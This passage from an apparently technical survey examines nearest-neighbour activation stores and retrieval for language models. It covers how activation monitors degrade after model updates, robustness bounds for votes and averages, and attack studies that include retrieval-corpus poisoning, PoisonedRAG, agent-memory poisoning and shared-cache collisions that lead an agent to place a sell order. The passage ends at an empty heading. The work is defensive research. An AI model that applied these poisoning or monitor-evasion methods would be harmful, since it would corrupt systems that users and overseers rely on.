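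HoReN requires a cosine of at least 0.85 before it applies a correction to Llama 3.1 8B. If its activations changed as much as the most affected ones in this comparison, which had a cosine of 0.79, even a word-for-word repeat of a stored prompt could fail to match its own key. HoReN takes its activations from a different point in the model, so the actual change could be larger or smaller.

Some systems would notice the change more than others. Suppose an update adds the same vector s to every activation. The squared distance from the new query to an old key k becomes

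‖q + s − k‖² = ‖q − k‖² + 2s·(q − k) + ‖s‖²

The last term is the same for every key. If s is at right angles to the differences between queries and keys, the middle term is zero, so every squared distance grows by the same amount and the neighbours keep their order and kNN-LM weights. But if ‖s‖² is large, no neighbour remains within a typical GRACE radius, so the corrections would silently stop working. A real update also changes the middle term, which can alter the order.

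A linear classifier is less sensitive because it responds only to movement along its own weight vector. In the models that Tsatsos tested, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° after distillation or instruction tuning, but the AUROC of the old classifiers on XSTest changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 points. The same rotation could affect a store much more, because a store compares activations along every direction.

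Old classifiers do not always work on updated models, though. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze classifiers for four safety-related properties and updated the underlying models. Quantisation, which stores weights with less precision to save memory, did little harm and made none of the 840 cases unusable, which Duan defined as an AUROC below 70%. LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, lowered AUROC by at least five points in 43% of cases and made 14% unusable. Large drops were most common in classifiers for private information (57% of cases) and least common in those trained on XSTest (8%), which may help to explain the smaller losses that Tsatsos found.

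### Whether old keys and vectors still work

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested old keys most directly, by searching the original Wikipedia store with queries from models they had trained with adapters. The correct word appeared among the neighbours slightly more often than before in all seven domains. On scientific papers, for example, the share rose from 77.5% to 79.9%. They believe the keys remained useful because adapters leave the original weights fixed.

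Keeping the original weights fixed is evidently not enough in general, since LoRA does this and still damaged many of the classifiers that Duan tested. The retrieval test was also lenient, because the correct word could appear anywhere among 1,000 neighbours, whereas GRACE uses only the nearest key. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not rebuild the Wikipedia store with the new models, so their experiment does not show how much better fresh keys would have worked.

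Bakker and Louizos compared old and refreshed examples, but for a classifier rather than a nearest-neighbour lookup. They trained classifiers on XSTest, fine-tuned the models to refuse certain requests, and measured how much AUROC fell. One anchor-based version used a single layer and another combined six. The ranges cover four combinations of fine-tuning method and number of training examples, with each result averaged over nine runs. Single-layer results are also averaged over the same six layers.

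| Classifier and stored examples | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 3B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no examples | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| One layer, old activations | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| One layer, refreshed activations | 2.6 to 7.6 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| Six layers, old activations | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Six layers, refreshed activations | 3.2 to 6.5 | 0.2 to 1.5 |

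Combining layers helped more consistently than refreshing the examples. Refreshing sometimes made results worse, probably because the classifier had learned from angles to the old activations. A nearest-neighbour vote has no trained classifier, so refreshing should work better with it, though its thresholds would still need recalibration.

Steering vectors also lose some of their effect when they are moved from one version of a model to another. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between models in the same family. In three base models, vectors from instruction-tuned or mathematics-trained relatives gave 28% to 74% of the improvement that each model's own vectors gave. The direction evidently still works in part, but anyone running a system with many stored vectors would need to test each kind of behaviour separately.

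### Repairing or rebuilding a store

An operator can keep old keys by translating new activations back into the old model's coordinates. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation to an approximation of the old one. The system then applies A to every new query. Duan used this method on classifiers and repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though by a modest standard: a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 70%. For private information, however, the results returned almost exactly to their original level.

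The necessary translation may be fairly simple. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of classifiers for a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 more training steps. A rotation recovered about half of the lost performance, and recovering the rest required a further change along roughly 16 to 64 directions. Nearest-neighbour search may need a more accurate translation than a classifier does, because small errors in any direction can change which key is closest.

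Rebuilding the store avoids these errors if the operator has kept the original text. For kNN-LM, Khandelwal and colleagues needed one pass of the model over the text, which took a fraction of the compute of one round of training. Building the search index for 103 million entries took about two hours on a single CPU. K-CAST would need to process only 2,400 arguments. Keeping a separate store for every version of a model takes more resources, which is why Bhardwaj and colleagues reused the old Wikipedia keys.

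Stores with trained values take more computation to rebuild. GRACE trains each replacement activation for 100 steps, so retraining 10,000 corrections after a model update would take a million steps. Some corrections may no longer be necessary because the new model already gives the right answer.

The original text can be used to transfer a store's labels to an unrelated model. Bakker and Louizos ran the same anchor texts through different models and moved a classifier between them without retraining it. They chose which model's classifier to reuse by testing candidates on other models, and the chosen classifier kept on average at least 85% of its AUROC above chance in each group of tasks. Ordinary classifiers moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B performed at chance on the same kinds of task, even though the two models have activations of the same length. The method failed when they moved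 a classifier for correct mathematical answers to GPT-OSS-20B. The moved classifier scored 52.4%, compared with about 78.5% for one trained on that model. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) similarly uses shared anchor texts to reconstruct a steering vector in a model that has no labelled examples of its own.

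## What can be proved about corrupted stores and altered inputs

An attacker can choose the entries in a store or the inputs that a system receives, and no set of experiments can cover every choice. Some limits on the damage hold whatever the attacker does, because they follow from how the system computes an output from the retrieved neighbours. Mixing probabilities or counting votes limits the damage from bad entries, but averaging vectors does so only if the system caps their lengths. The guarantees for altered inputs are much weaker.

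### Mixed probabilities

In kNN-LM, corrupting the store changes the store's prediction but not the model's. If the store's probability for a word moves from s to s′, the word's final probability changes by

λ × (s′ − s)

Since s and s′ both lie between 0 and 1, the change is at most λ, even if the attacker controls every entry. The same limit applies to the combined probability of any group of words, such as all insults.

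The limit is least reassuring for words to which the model gives a very low probability. With λ = 0.25, a corrupted store can raise a word's probability from one in a million to one in four. If the system always picks the most probable word, an attacker can make word C beat word A whenever the model's probability for A exceeds its probability for C by less than λ ÷ (1 − λ), which is a third when λ = 0.25. At 0.65, the value that Khandelwal and colleagues used for a new domain, the ratio is above 1, so the attacker can always choose the word. If λ varies with the closeness of the match, as in Drozdov and colleagues' system, the guarantee must be calculated from the largest λ, and a planted near-copy may trigger that value.

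Small effects build up over a long text. Each word sampled from the mixture comes from the store with probability λ and from the model otherwise. Corruption cannot affect a passage in which every word came from the model, so the chance that it changes a passage of T words is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^T. With λ = 0.25, that limit is 25% for one word, 76% for five and 94% for ten.

Making a model produce a particular harmful passage is harder than changing its output in some way. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which studies poisoned training data, uses "stability" for protection against any change and "validity" for protection against targeted, harmful changes. Suppose an attacker wants a specific five-word passage, and the model gives almost no probability to any of the words. The chance of producing the passage is at most 0.25⁵, or about one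 in 1,000. But the first word may make the others more likely. If the model then gives each of the other four words a probability of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.25 × 0.925⁴, or about 18%.

### Majority votes

Suppose that a of the k neighbours carry the winning label and b carry the other. An inserted entry can add a vote for the losing label and push a winning vote out of the list. A deleted entry can remove a winning vote and let a losing one move up. Each change narrows the gap by at most 2, so e inserted or deleted entries cannot change the result if

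a − b > 2e

With k = 32 and a vote of 25–7, the gap is 18. Eight bad entries can change the vote to 17–15, and a ninth can produce a tie. With k = 1, as in GRACE, the gap is 1, so a single bad entry can change the result.

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any number of labels, where b is the runner-up's number of votes. If ties go to the original winner, nine bad entries cannot change the result of the 25 to 7 vote. The proof requires a fixed rule for choosing between entries at equal distances, because a random choice could change the neighbours even without an attack.

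Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody show in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021) that the bound is exact when an attacker can replace entries. Relabelling nine of the 25 winning neighbours produces the tie. In their experiments, an attacker who could only delete entries needed many more changes. Deletion helps the attacker only if the next-nearest entries carry the wrong label.

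The bound covers K-CAST's vote, but it needs a small adjustment for a detector with a different threshold. SALLIE averages the share of malicious neighbours over several layers. Each bad input adds an entry at every layer, so if each layer uses k neighbours, one bad input can move the average by up to 1/k. With k = 11, an average share of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, two bad inputs cannot change the detector's decision, but three might.

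A gate can also use the distance to a particular neighbour, such as the 32nd in Dalili and colleagues' nearest-neighbour gate. Inserting eight entries cannot reduce this distance below the old distance to the 24th neighbour, and deleting eight cannot raise it above the old distance to the 40th. These distances may differ by only a few per cent, but a 1% change was enough to move that gate from 0.5 to 0.88.

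### Averages and exponential weights

An average of k steering vectors has no comparable limit. Replacing one vector v with v′ moves the average by (v′ − v) ÷ k, and v′ can be as long as the attacker likes. If 32 honest vectors have length 1, replacing one with a vector of length 320 moves the average by about 10, while the other 31 together contribute less than 1 to its length. Rescaling the average to a fixed length does not help, because the long vector still determines its direction.

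Capping every vector's length at c before averaging restores a limit on how far corrupted vectors can move the average. Replacing e of the k vectors then moves it by at most 2ec ÷ k, which is 0.5 when eight of 32 vectors are replaced and c = 1. If the original vectors point in nearly the same direction, their average has a length of about 1 and keeps its general direction after the replacement, but if they partly cancel and their average has a length of only 0.3, the eight corrupted vectors could reverse it.

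When a system computes its own vectors, an attacker who can supply only text cannot make them arbitrarily long. DSEM, for example, subtracts one activation from another, so the resulting vector cannot be longer than the sum of the two activations' lengths. This limit is loose, since differences computed from ordinary text may be far shorter. An attacker who can write directly to the store's files can insert vectors of any length.

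Other ways of combining entries are more robust than a plain average. *FCert* (2024) classifies an input by a robust distance to each class's stored examples, and can keep the right label even when one of three examples in each class is bad. For example, if the three distances are 2, 3 and 4, replacing any one example leaves their median between 2 and 4. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines retrieved text passages using a rule that provably limits how far poisoned passages can shift the result. It also requires accuracy to stay above a chosen level, because a system could otherwise resist poisoning by refusing every question.

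As the earlier example with three neighbours showed, kNN-LM's exponential weights also let one planted entry dominate. If the entry at distance zero carries word B, which already had 26% of the store's weight, the weights become:

| Squared distance | Word | exp(−d) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B (planted) | 1.000 | 0.67 |
| 1 | A | 0.368 | 0.24 |
| 2 | B | 0.135 | 0.09 |

B's share rises to about 0.76, which raises its final probability by about 0.12 when λ = 0.25. The attacker can reach distance zero by submitting the exact context with a different next word, since the same text produces the same key.

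Retrieving more neighbours gives little protection. If a planted entry's squared distance is smaller than everyone else's by Δ, its weight is

1 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × exp(−Δ))

The attacker's entry takes half the weight when its advantage Δ equals ln(k − 1), which is 3.4 for 32 neighbours and 6.9 for 1,024. Increasing k 32-fold only doubles the advantage the attacker needs. Raising the temperature does more, because it multiplies the required advantage. At Goodtriever's default temperature of 100, Δ would have to be 693 for 1,024 neighbours.

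### How much protection votes give in practice

Jia and colleagues measure certified accuracy, the accuracy a system is guaranteed to keep under any attack of up to e changes. They find a lower limit by counting the test inputs for which the vote is correct and the lead is large enough. They tested this on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

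Bagging and deep partition aggregation (DPA) train many classifiers on parts of the data and let them vote. One bad example can corrupt two of DPA's classifiers and every bagging classifier whose sample includes it, but it can corrupt only one vote among nearest neighbours. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, a vote among all entries within a fixed radius had a certified accuracy 22.9 points higher than bagging and 40.8 points higher than DPA.

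Better representations also raised certified accuracy, by 43.0 points on CIFAR10 with 500 poisoned examples, when Jia and colleagues took the vectors from CLIP, a large pretrained image model. This is encouraging for stores of activations, although the guarantee assumes that nobody has poisoned the model that produces the vectors.

Gao and colleagues let the attacker change the store differently for each test image. With a large k, accuracy on MNIST stayed at around 80% after 100 of the 60,000 stored entries were replaced. Raising k reduced accuracy slightly when there was no attack.

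Such large votes need many relevant entries. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000, more than twice the size of K-CAST's store of 2,400 arguments. If K-CAST's store were spread evenly over its 27 pairs of premise forms, each pair would have about 89 arguments. A unanimous vote among those would tolerate 44 bad entries, but a larger k would include arguments with other premise forms, whose validity may be irrelevant.

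The certificate also assumes that k is fixed. Operators often choose k by testing several values on the stored data, which lets bad entries influence the choice. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) examined this situation. Jia and colleagues' method left 38.1% of MNIST cases undecided with 180 bad entries, and 90.0% of CIFAR10 cases with 150. A slower method that also searched for successful attacks left 2.0% of the MNIST cases and none of the CIFAR10 cases undecided. The operator has no guarantee for an undecided case, although it may not be vulnerable.

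All these results need a limit on how many entries an attacker can add. *SMSR* (2026) takes a certificate based on randomly leaving out data and adapts it to agents that store text memories. It too assumes the attacker controls a limited number of the entries considered. In the system it studies, the agent saves an entry after every interaction, and later users search the same memory. Without a limit on writing, an attacker could keep adding entries until the vote changed.

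### Moving the input

An attacker who cannot touch the store can still alter the query. Suppose the nearest entry with the right label is at distance r and the nearest with a wrong label is at distance w. Moving the query by m can increase r by at most m and reduce w by at most m. A single-neighbour lookup therefore keeps its answer as long as

m < (w − r) ÷ 2

For a vote among three with two labels, the same formula works with the second-nearest entry of each label.

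The robustness radius of a nearest-neighbour classifier is the shortest distance a query has to move before its label changes. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, prove that for any fixed number of neighbours k, this radius shrinks towards zero as the store grows, wherever inputs of the same kind can have either label. This could apply, for example, to comments that some annotators call toxic and others do not.

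A larger store contains more small neighbourhoods, and some of them will be misleading by chance. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a region go against the majority. With k = 5, at least three of the five neighbours carry the minority label in about 0.9% of neighbourhoods, or about nine in 1,000 separate neighbourhoods. As entries accumulate, the closest misleading neighbourhood gets nearer to any given query, so an attacker can reach it with a smaller change to the query, even though average accuracy can remain high.

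A larger k makes misleading neighbourhoods rarer. Wang and colleagues prove that nearest neighbours approach the robustness of the best possible classifier if k grows in proportion to at least

√(d × n × ln n)

where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of entries. Leaving out constant factors, this is about 1.4 million for kNN-LM's Wikipedia store, which has 103 million keys of 1,024 numbers. Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved 1,024. For 2,400 activations of 4,096 numbers, it is about 8,700, more than the whole store. Wang and colleagues call such values too high to use, and leave open whether a smaller k would be enough.

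They propose pruning the store instead. Their method keeps entries whose labels agree confidently with those around them, and removes others until no two entries with different labels lie within a chosen distance. It then labels each input using the single nearest neighbour. In tests against several attacks, pruning generally worked best on data with two or seven dimensions. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with 784 dimensions and 2,000 training examples, it was slightly less accurate against small changes to the input and more accurate against large ones. Activation stores usually have thousands of dimensions, so they resemble this harder case. Pruning could also remove unusual but correct entries, which are often the reason for having a store.

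### Hubs

In high-dimensional spaces, a few points can be among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović call this hubness in *Hubs in Space* (2010). They count how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, but the distribution of counts becomes lopsided as dimensions are added. For 10,000 random points and k = 5, its skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Hubness also tended to increase with dimension across 50 real datasets.

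This happens because distances in high dimensions tend to become nearly equal. A point slightly closer to the mean of the data is slightly closer to almost every other point, and when distances are this similar, that is enough to determine which point is nearest. Nearly equal distances also shrink the margin w − r, so a little noise can change the nearest neighbour.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, found hubs among language model activations. They took the last activation from each of 50,000 short text extracts and found its ten nearest neighbours. They counted an extract as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. The table gives results for a collection of mixed text.

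| Model | Hubs, Euclidean distance | Largest hub's count | Hubs, vectors scaled to length 1 | Largest hub's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 404 | 887 | 156 | 455 |
| OPT 6.7B | 181 | 700 | 180 | 707 |
| OLMo 7B | 41 | 220 | 41 | 220 |
| Mistral 7B | 292 | 2,723 | 201 | 596 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85 | 279 | 34 | 164 |

Many of the hubs had little connection in meaning to the extracts near them, so a mislabelled hub could cause errors on many unrelated inputs. Scaling the vectors to equal length made the largest hub in Mistral much smaller but made almost no difference in OPT and OLMo.

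An attacker who can write keys directly can try to create a hub by placing a key at the mean of the stored activations. The average squared distance between two random activations is twice the average squared distance from one activation to the mean. In a standard example with 300 dimensions, random points lie about 25 apart and none are closer than 20, but a key at the mean is only about 17 from each of them. Real activations form clusters, so relevant entries may still be closer to a query than the planted key is. Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, find that the region around the mean is nearly empty, so a key planted there has few competitors. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports that a natural hub ranked first for 102 of 25,000 queries, while a crafted one ranked first for more than 21,000.

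The vote bound still holds when an attacker plants hubs, but it does little to limit the total damage because it counts bad entries separately for each query. Nine planted hubs could enter the neighbour lists of thousands of queries at once. Jia and colleagues get a stronger joint guarantee for votes within a fixed radius. Deleting an entry from such a vote never brings in a replacement, so an attacker may be able to change either of two results but not both. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not arise when neighbours are defined by a fixed radius. This favours systems that check absolute distance, as GRACE does, over those that always use the k nearest entries.

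### Where the guarantees stop

The guarantees for altered inputs cover only bounded changes to activations, but an attacker changes text. Replacing one word may move an activation a long way, and none of these proofs limits that distance. Rizwan and colleagues' example of Pittsburgh and Portsmouth shows that activations that are close together need not be close in meaning. An altered prompt also changes the model's own prediction, so the λ bound does not cover it.

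The vote bound is stated in terms of entries, not documents. kNN-LM stores an entry for every token, so a document that repeats a sentence nine times can add nine similar keys. An operator who wants to tolerate eight bad documents would have to limit how many neighbours can come from each document.

The bound also assumes that a bad entry leaves the distances between the query and the honest entries unchanged. This assumption fails if the system recalculates its whitening or retrains its key network on the corrupted store. A few bad entries could then change which honest entries are nearest. Fitting these components on separate, trusted data avoids the problem.

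Approximate search can cause a similar failure. If the clusters and compression rules in a FAISS index stay fixed, an inserted entry can displace others from the results but does not change their scores, so the vote bound still holds for the neighbours the search returns. Rebuilding the index with the bad entries included can change many neighbours at once. In an index that follows links between entries, even one insertion may change the path the search takes.

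Many approximate search methods guarantee only that the entry they return is within some factor of the smallest distance. This guarantee is weak when distances are nearly equal. If the nearest entry is at distance 20 and most others are at about 25, a search that allows a factor of 1.25 could return any of about half the entries in the store.

Such guarantees may also hold only if the queries do not depend on earlier answers. An attacker who sees the results can use them to find inputs on which the search fails. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) demonstrates this for a standard method of finding the farthest point, a related problem. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) presents nearest-neighbour methods designed for an attacker who controls both the data and the sequence of queries.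 Some of these methods hide the algorithm's random choices from the attacker. Others, for data with few dimensions relative to the number of queries, are with high probability correct on every possible query. The methods guarantee that the search finds a close entry, but not that the entry's label is right.

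## Attack experiments on stores and neighbours

Attack experiments measure how much an attacker has to change and how much access the attacker needs to do it. An attacker can craft an input whose nearest neighbours are the wrong entries, insert entries that many inputs will retrieve, or change the value stored under a legitimate key. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and stores of text, so it applies only indirectly to stores of activations.

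### Crafting an input

Security researchers first took up nearest neighbours as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a model misclassify them. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed to catch such inputs by checking whether training examples supported the model's answer. Their system, DkNN, finds the 75 nearest training images at each layer of an image classifier and counts the neighbours whose label differs from a candidate answer. The answer's credibility is the share of 750 held-out images that have at least as many disagreeing neighbours. If 30 of them do, the credibility is 0.04.

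DkNN did well against some attacks designed for ordinary networks. On handwritten digits altered by one standard attack, DkNN was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the network alone. Against a second attack, DkNN was right only 16.8% of the time, though it gave most of its wrong answers low credibility.

Papernot and McDaniel also tested an attack that, unlike these, targeted the neighbours. The attacker knew the training set and altered each image to try to match the first-layer activation of an image from another class. This fooled DkNN on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of photographed house numbers. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous to people as well.

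In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) found a much stronger attack on the handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. DkNN's answer depends only on the majority of neighbours across the layers, so the attacker altered an image to make most of its neighbours wrong instead of making it imitate one particular image. The attacker had full access to the stored examples, the network's weights, k, the distance measure and the held-out images.

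| Attack on DkNN | Limit on the change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| Papernot and McDaniel | 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | 0.2 per pixel | 17.4% |
| Papernot and McDaniel | Equal overall change | 50.0% |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | Equal overall change | 0.6% |

Rejecting answers with credibility below 0.1 helped, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.2%. Although Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed their attack to raise credibility, 28% of the adversarial images with changes of up to 0.2 still passed, as did 43% of those with changes of up to 0.3.

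A vote among 75 neighbours per layer gave little protection because the votes are not independent. A vote margin protects against a few bad entries, but moving the query into the wrong region replaces most of its neighbours at once.

Comparing activations instead of raw pixels also seems to have made the attack easier. When Sitawarin and Wagner attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that compared raw pixels, the successful images differed from the originals by an average distance of 6.6, compared with 2.2 for DkNN. The two classifiers used different distance measures, but the gap suggests that the network turns some small changes in an image into large changes in its activations.

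Monitors that read a language model's activations may have a similar weakness, although attackers must change words and cannot adjust an input by arbitrarily small amounts.

### Inserting entries that many inputs retrieve

An attacker who can add to a store may not need to control the input. Zhong, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), using search systems that turn questions and passages into vectors and retrieve the passages closest to each question. Their attacker needs permission to add text, the weights of the encoder (the model that computes the vectors) and a sample of typical questions. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the original experiments gave the attacker a complete set of training questions.

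The store held 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how often at least one planted passage appeared among the top 20 results for questions the attacker had not seen.

| Encoder | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on web searches | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

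The basic version of Contriever, trained without labelled question-passage pairs, was by far the most vulnerable. With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the store, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every encoder in the table.

The single passage that reached 84.2% of questions is an adversarial hub, an entry crafted to lie close to many queries. The hub in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* is a more extreme case, as it ranked first for most queries. Zhong and colleagues' hubs also worked on unfamiliar subjects. In a store of 57,000 passages, fifty passages optimised on general questions appeared in the results for 94.1% of questions about finance. The passages did not work on other encoders, where success was below 0.5% even for a close relative of Contriever.

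### Limiting the length of keys

These hubs depended on unusually long vectors. Contriever ranks passages by dot product, which multiplies the lengths of the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. For a query of length 1, a key of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.8, while a key of length 3 with a cosine of 0.4 scores 1.2. A long key can therefore outrank keys with a higher cosine for many queries.

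Zhong and colleagues shortened every key longer than 1.75 to that length. The success rate of an attack with 50 planted passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Ignoring length, as cosine similarity does, reduced the attack's success rate to 0.0% and retrieval accuracy to 49.8%. They did not test an attacker who knew about the limit and worked around it.

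Most activation stores would gain little from the same limit on key length. HoReN and K-CAST already ignore length. kNN-LM and GRACE use Euclidean distance, which places a very long key far from ordinary queries, so extra length makes an attacker's key less likely to be retrieved. A hub in those two systems would have to lie near the middle of the data, where a limit on length would not remove it.

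### Targeting a single question

An attacker who knows which question to target does not need hubs. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question after reading retrieved passages. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds five passages written for that question. In the weaker of two versions, the attacker has no access to the encoder.

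That version of the attack produced the chosen answer for 97% of 100 target questions when Google's PaLM 2 read five passages per question from a store of 2.7 million. Success was 99% in a store of 5.2 million passages and 91% in one of 8.8 million. For the first set of questions, it was still 95% in a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The size of the store hardly matters, because the planted passages compete only with passages relevant to the same question. The system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of other questions, and none of the answers to those questions changed.

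The same experiments show that getting a passage retrieved is not enough to change an answer. The retriever returned passages built like Zhong and colleagues' hubs almost every time, but they produced the attacker's chosen answer for only 1% of questions. A text has to match the question and also mislead the model that reads it. In an activation store, the key and the value are separate, so an attacker who can write both can use the key to match the question and the value to mislead the model.

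Limiting the length of vectors doesn't stop targeted attacks. In *PoisonedRAG*, these attacks succeeded 99% of the time when the system compared vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The paper also tests filters for duplicate and unnatural text. The duplicate filter had no effect, and the filter for unnatural text could not catch most planted passages without also flagging many genuine ones.

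Retrieving more passages worked better, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions with 50 passages per question, when only about one in ten was planted. A majority vote would have rejected the 5 planted passages if the other 45 had all supported the right answer, but a language model does not count votes, and genuine passages may not mention the answer at all. K-CAST's neighbours always carry a label, so a larger k should protect it more reliably than extra passages did here, as long as enough stored arguments are relevant.

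### Poisoned agent memories

To attack an AI agent through its memory, an attacker must also first get text into that memory. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates three steps: the agent has to save the bad information, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it. The attacker in that study only needs to place content in an outside source that the agent reads, without accessing the memory itself.

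Attacks vary widely in how often they get information saved and later retrieved. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), four memory systems saved the attacker's information more than 95% of the time, while Mem0 saved it less than half the time. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that one memory system retrieved poisoned memories for 90% to 95% of later queries on closely related subjects, but for 3% to 8% of queries on distant ones.

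*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) measured the final effect of attacks by someone who could only send queries. The memory already held six correct records about the targeted case. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Memories retrieved | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

Here, retrieving more memories helped the attacker, the opposite of the result in *PoisonedRAG*, probably because the bad entries ranked differently. The bad passages in *PoisonedRAG* were usually the closest matches, so retrieving more could only add genuine ones. In the agent's memory, the correct records seem to have ranked above the bad ones, so retrieving more let the bad ones in. *MemPoison* (2026) shows both effects in one experiment with five bad records. The attack's success rose until the agent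 retrieved five memories and fell after that.

Existing records offer some protection against poisoning. According to the study with six correct records, a real memory with many more would be much harder to poison, and *MemoryDojo* found that a history of ordinary conversations weakened the attack in all the systems it tested. But records on other subjects may not help much, since *PoisonedRAG* succeeded in a store of millions of passages.

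### Collisions in shared caches

A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses them for similar questions to save computation. Like GRACE, it needs only one sufficiently close key to return a stored answer. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could make an unrelated question match a planted entry. The attacker can only send questions to a service that shares its cache between users. The service itself stores the harmful answer and later returns it to a victim who asks an innocent question.

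Zhang and colleagues planted one entry for each of 50 ordinary questions. None of the questions matched a harmful entry without the attack.

| System | Questions that matched the planted entry |
|---|---|
| GPTCache, saved answers | 86.9% |
| SemShareKV, saved attention keys and values | 85.8% |
| Service on Amazon's Bedrock | 80.6% |
| Microsoft's Azure | 88.3% |

The SemShareKV result is the closest of these to an attack on stored activations, because the system saves part of the model's internal state. In that system, 83.0% of the victims' questions led to a response that followed the attacker's instruction. However, SemShareKV uses a vector that represents the question's text to choose what to reuse, and the saved values affect the answer only through attention.

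In an agent that reused the results of earlier tool calls, the attack lowered answer accuracy from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, a question about market news also caused a financial agent to place a sell order.

They blame the matching rule. A cache is useful only if it matches different wordings of the same question, but looser matching makes attacks easier. If a saved answer is suitable for a share s of questions but matches a larger share h, at least 1 − s/h of its matches are wrong. With s = 5% and h = 8%, that is 37.5%. Choosing the radius of a GRACE entry involves the same tradeoff.

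Hiding the encoder helped only partly. Planted entries matched 92% to 94% of the time when the attacker used the same encoder as the cache, and 50% to 87% when the attacker used a different one. The attack transferred between encoders far better than Zhong and colleagues found, perhaps because matching one known question is easier than matching thousands of unknown ones.

Adding secret text to every question before computing its vector reduced matches by at most 21 percentage points. A separate cache for each user would stop one user's entries from reaching another. Zhang and colleagues argue for this but did not measure it, and it would reduce the savings that justify having a cache. It also would not stop an indirect attack, in which the victim's own agent reads the attacker's text and saves it. To prevent that, the operator would also have to control which outside sources can lead to a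 new entry.

### Removing entries that disagree with their neighbours

An operator can also check entries after they arrive. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested a filter against clean-label poisoning of image classifiers. The attacker adds training images that look correctly labelled to a person but have activations close to those of a target image from another class. A classifier trained on these images then mislabels the target. The attacker doesn't control the labels, but needs a way to get images into the training set and a model to compute how to alter them.

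The filter removes a training image if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours. The bad images lie among images of the target's class, so most of their neighbours have that class's label and the filter removes them. This should work when k is more than twice the number of bad images.

Peri and colleagues tested the neighbour filter, with k = 5,000, on 16 sets of 50 bad images. It removed 799 of the 800 bad images and 0.6% of the clean ones, and none of the attacks then succeeded. Removing the images farthest from the centre of their class caught only 395 of the bad images. In a second test, with five bad images among about 500, the neighbour filter removed nearly all of the bad images but discarded 4.3% of the clean ones.

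*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) found that most of the bad images passed the filter when they outnumbered the images in the target's true class, because they had become one another's neighbours. In another test, stopping the attack completely required k above 150 and removed more than 70 images, 45 of which were clean.

The filter would suit stores such as K-CAST's and SALLIE's, which have few labels and many examples of each. It would not suit kNN-LM, where similar contexts often correctly have different next words, or GRACE, where a correct entry may be the only one about its subject. The filter also compares only labels, so it would not detect a change to a stored steering vector.

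### Altering the value behind a legitimate key

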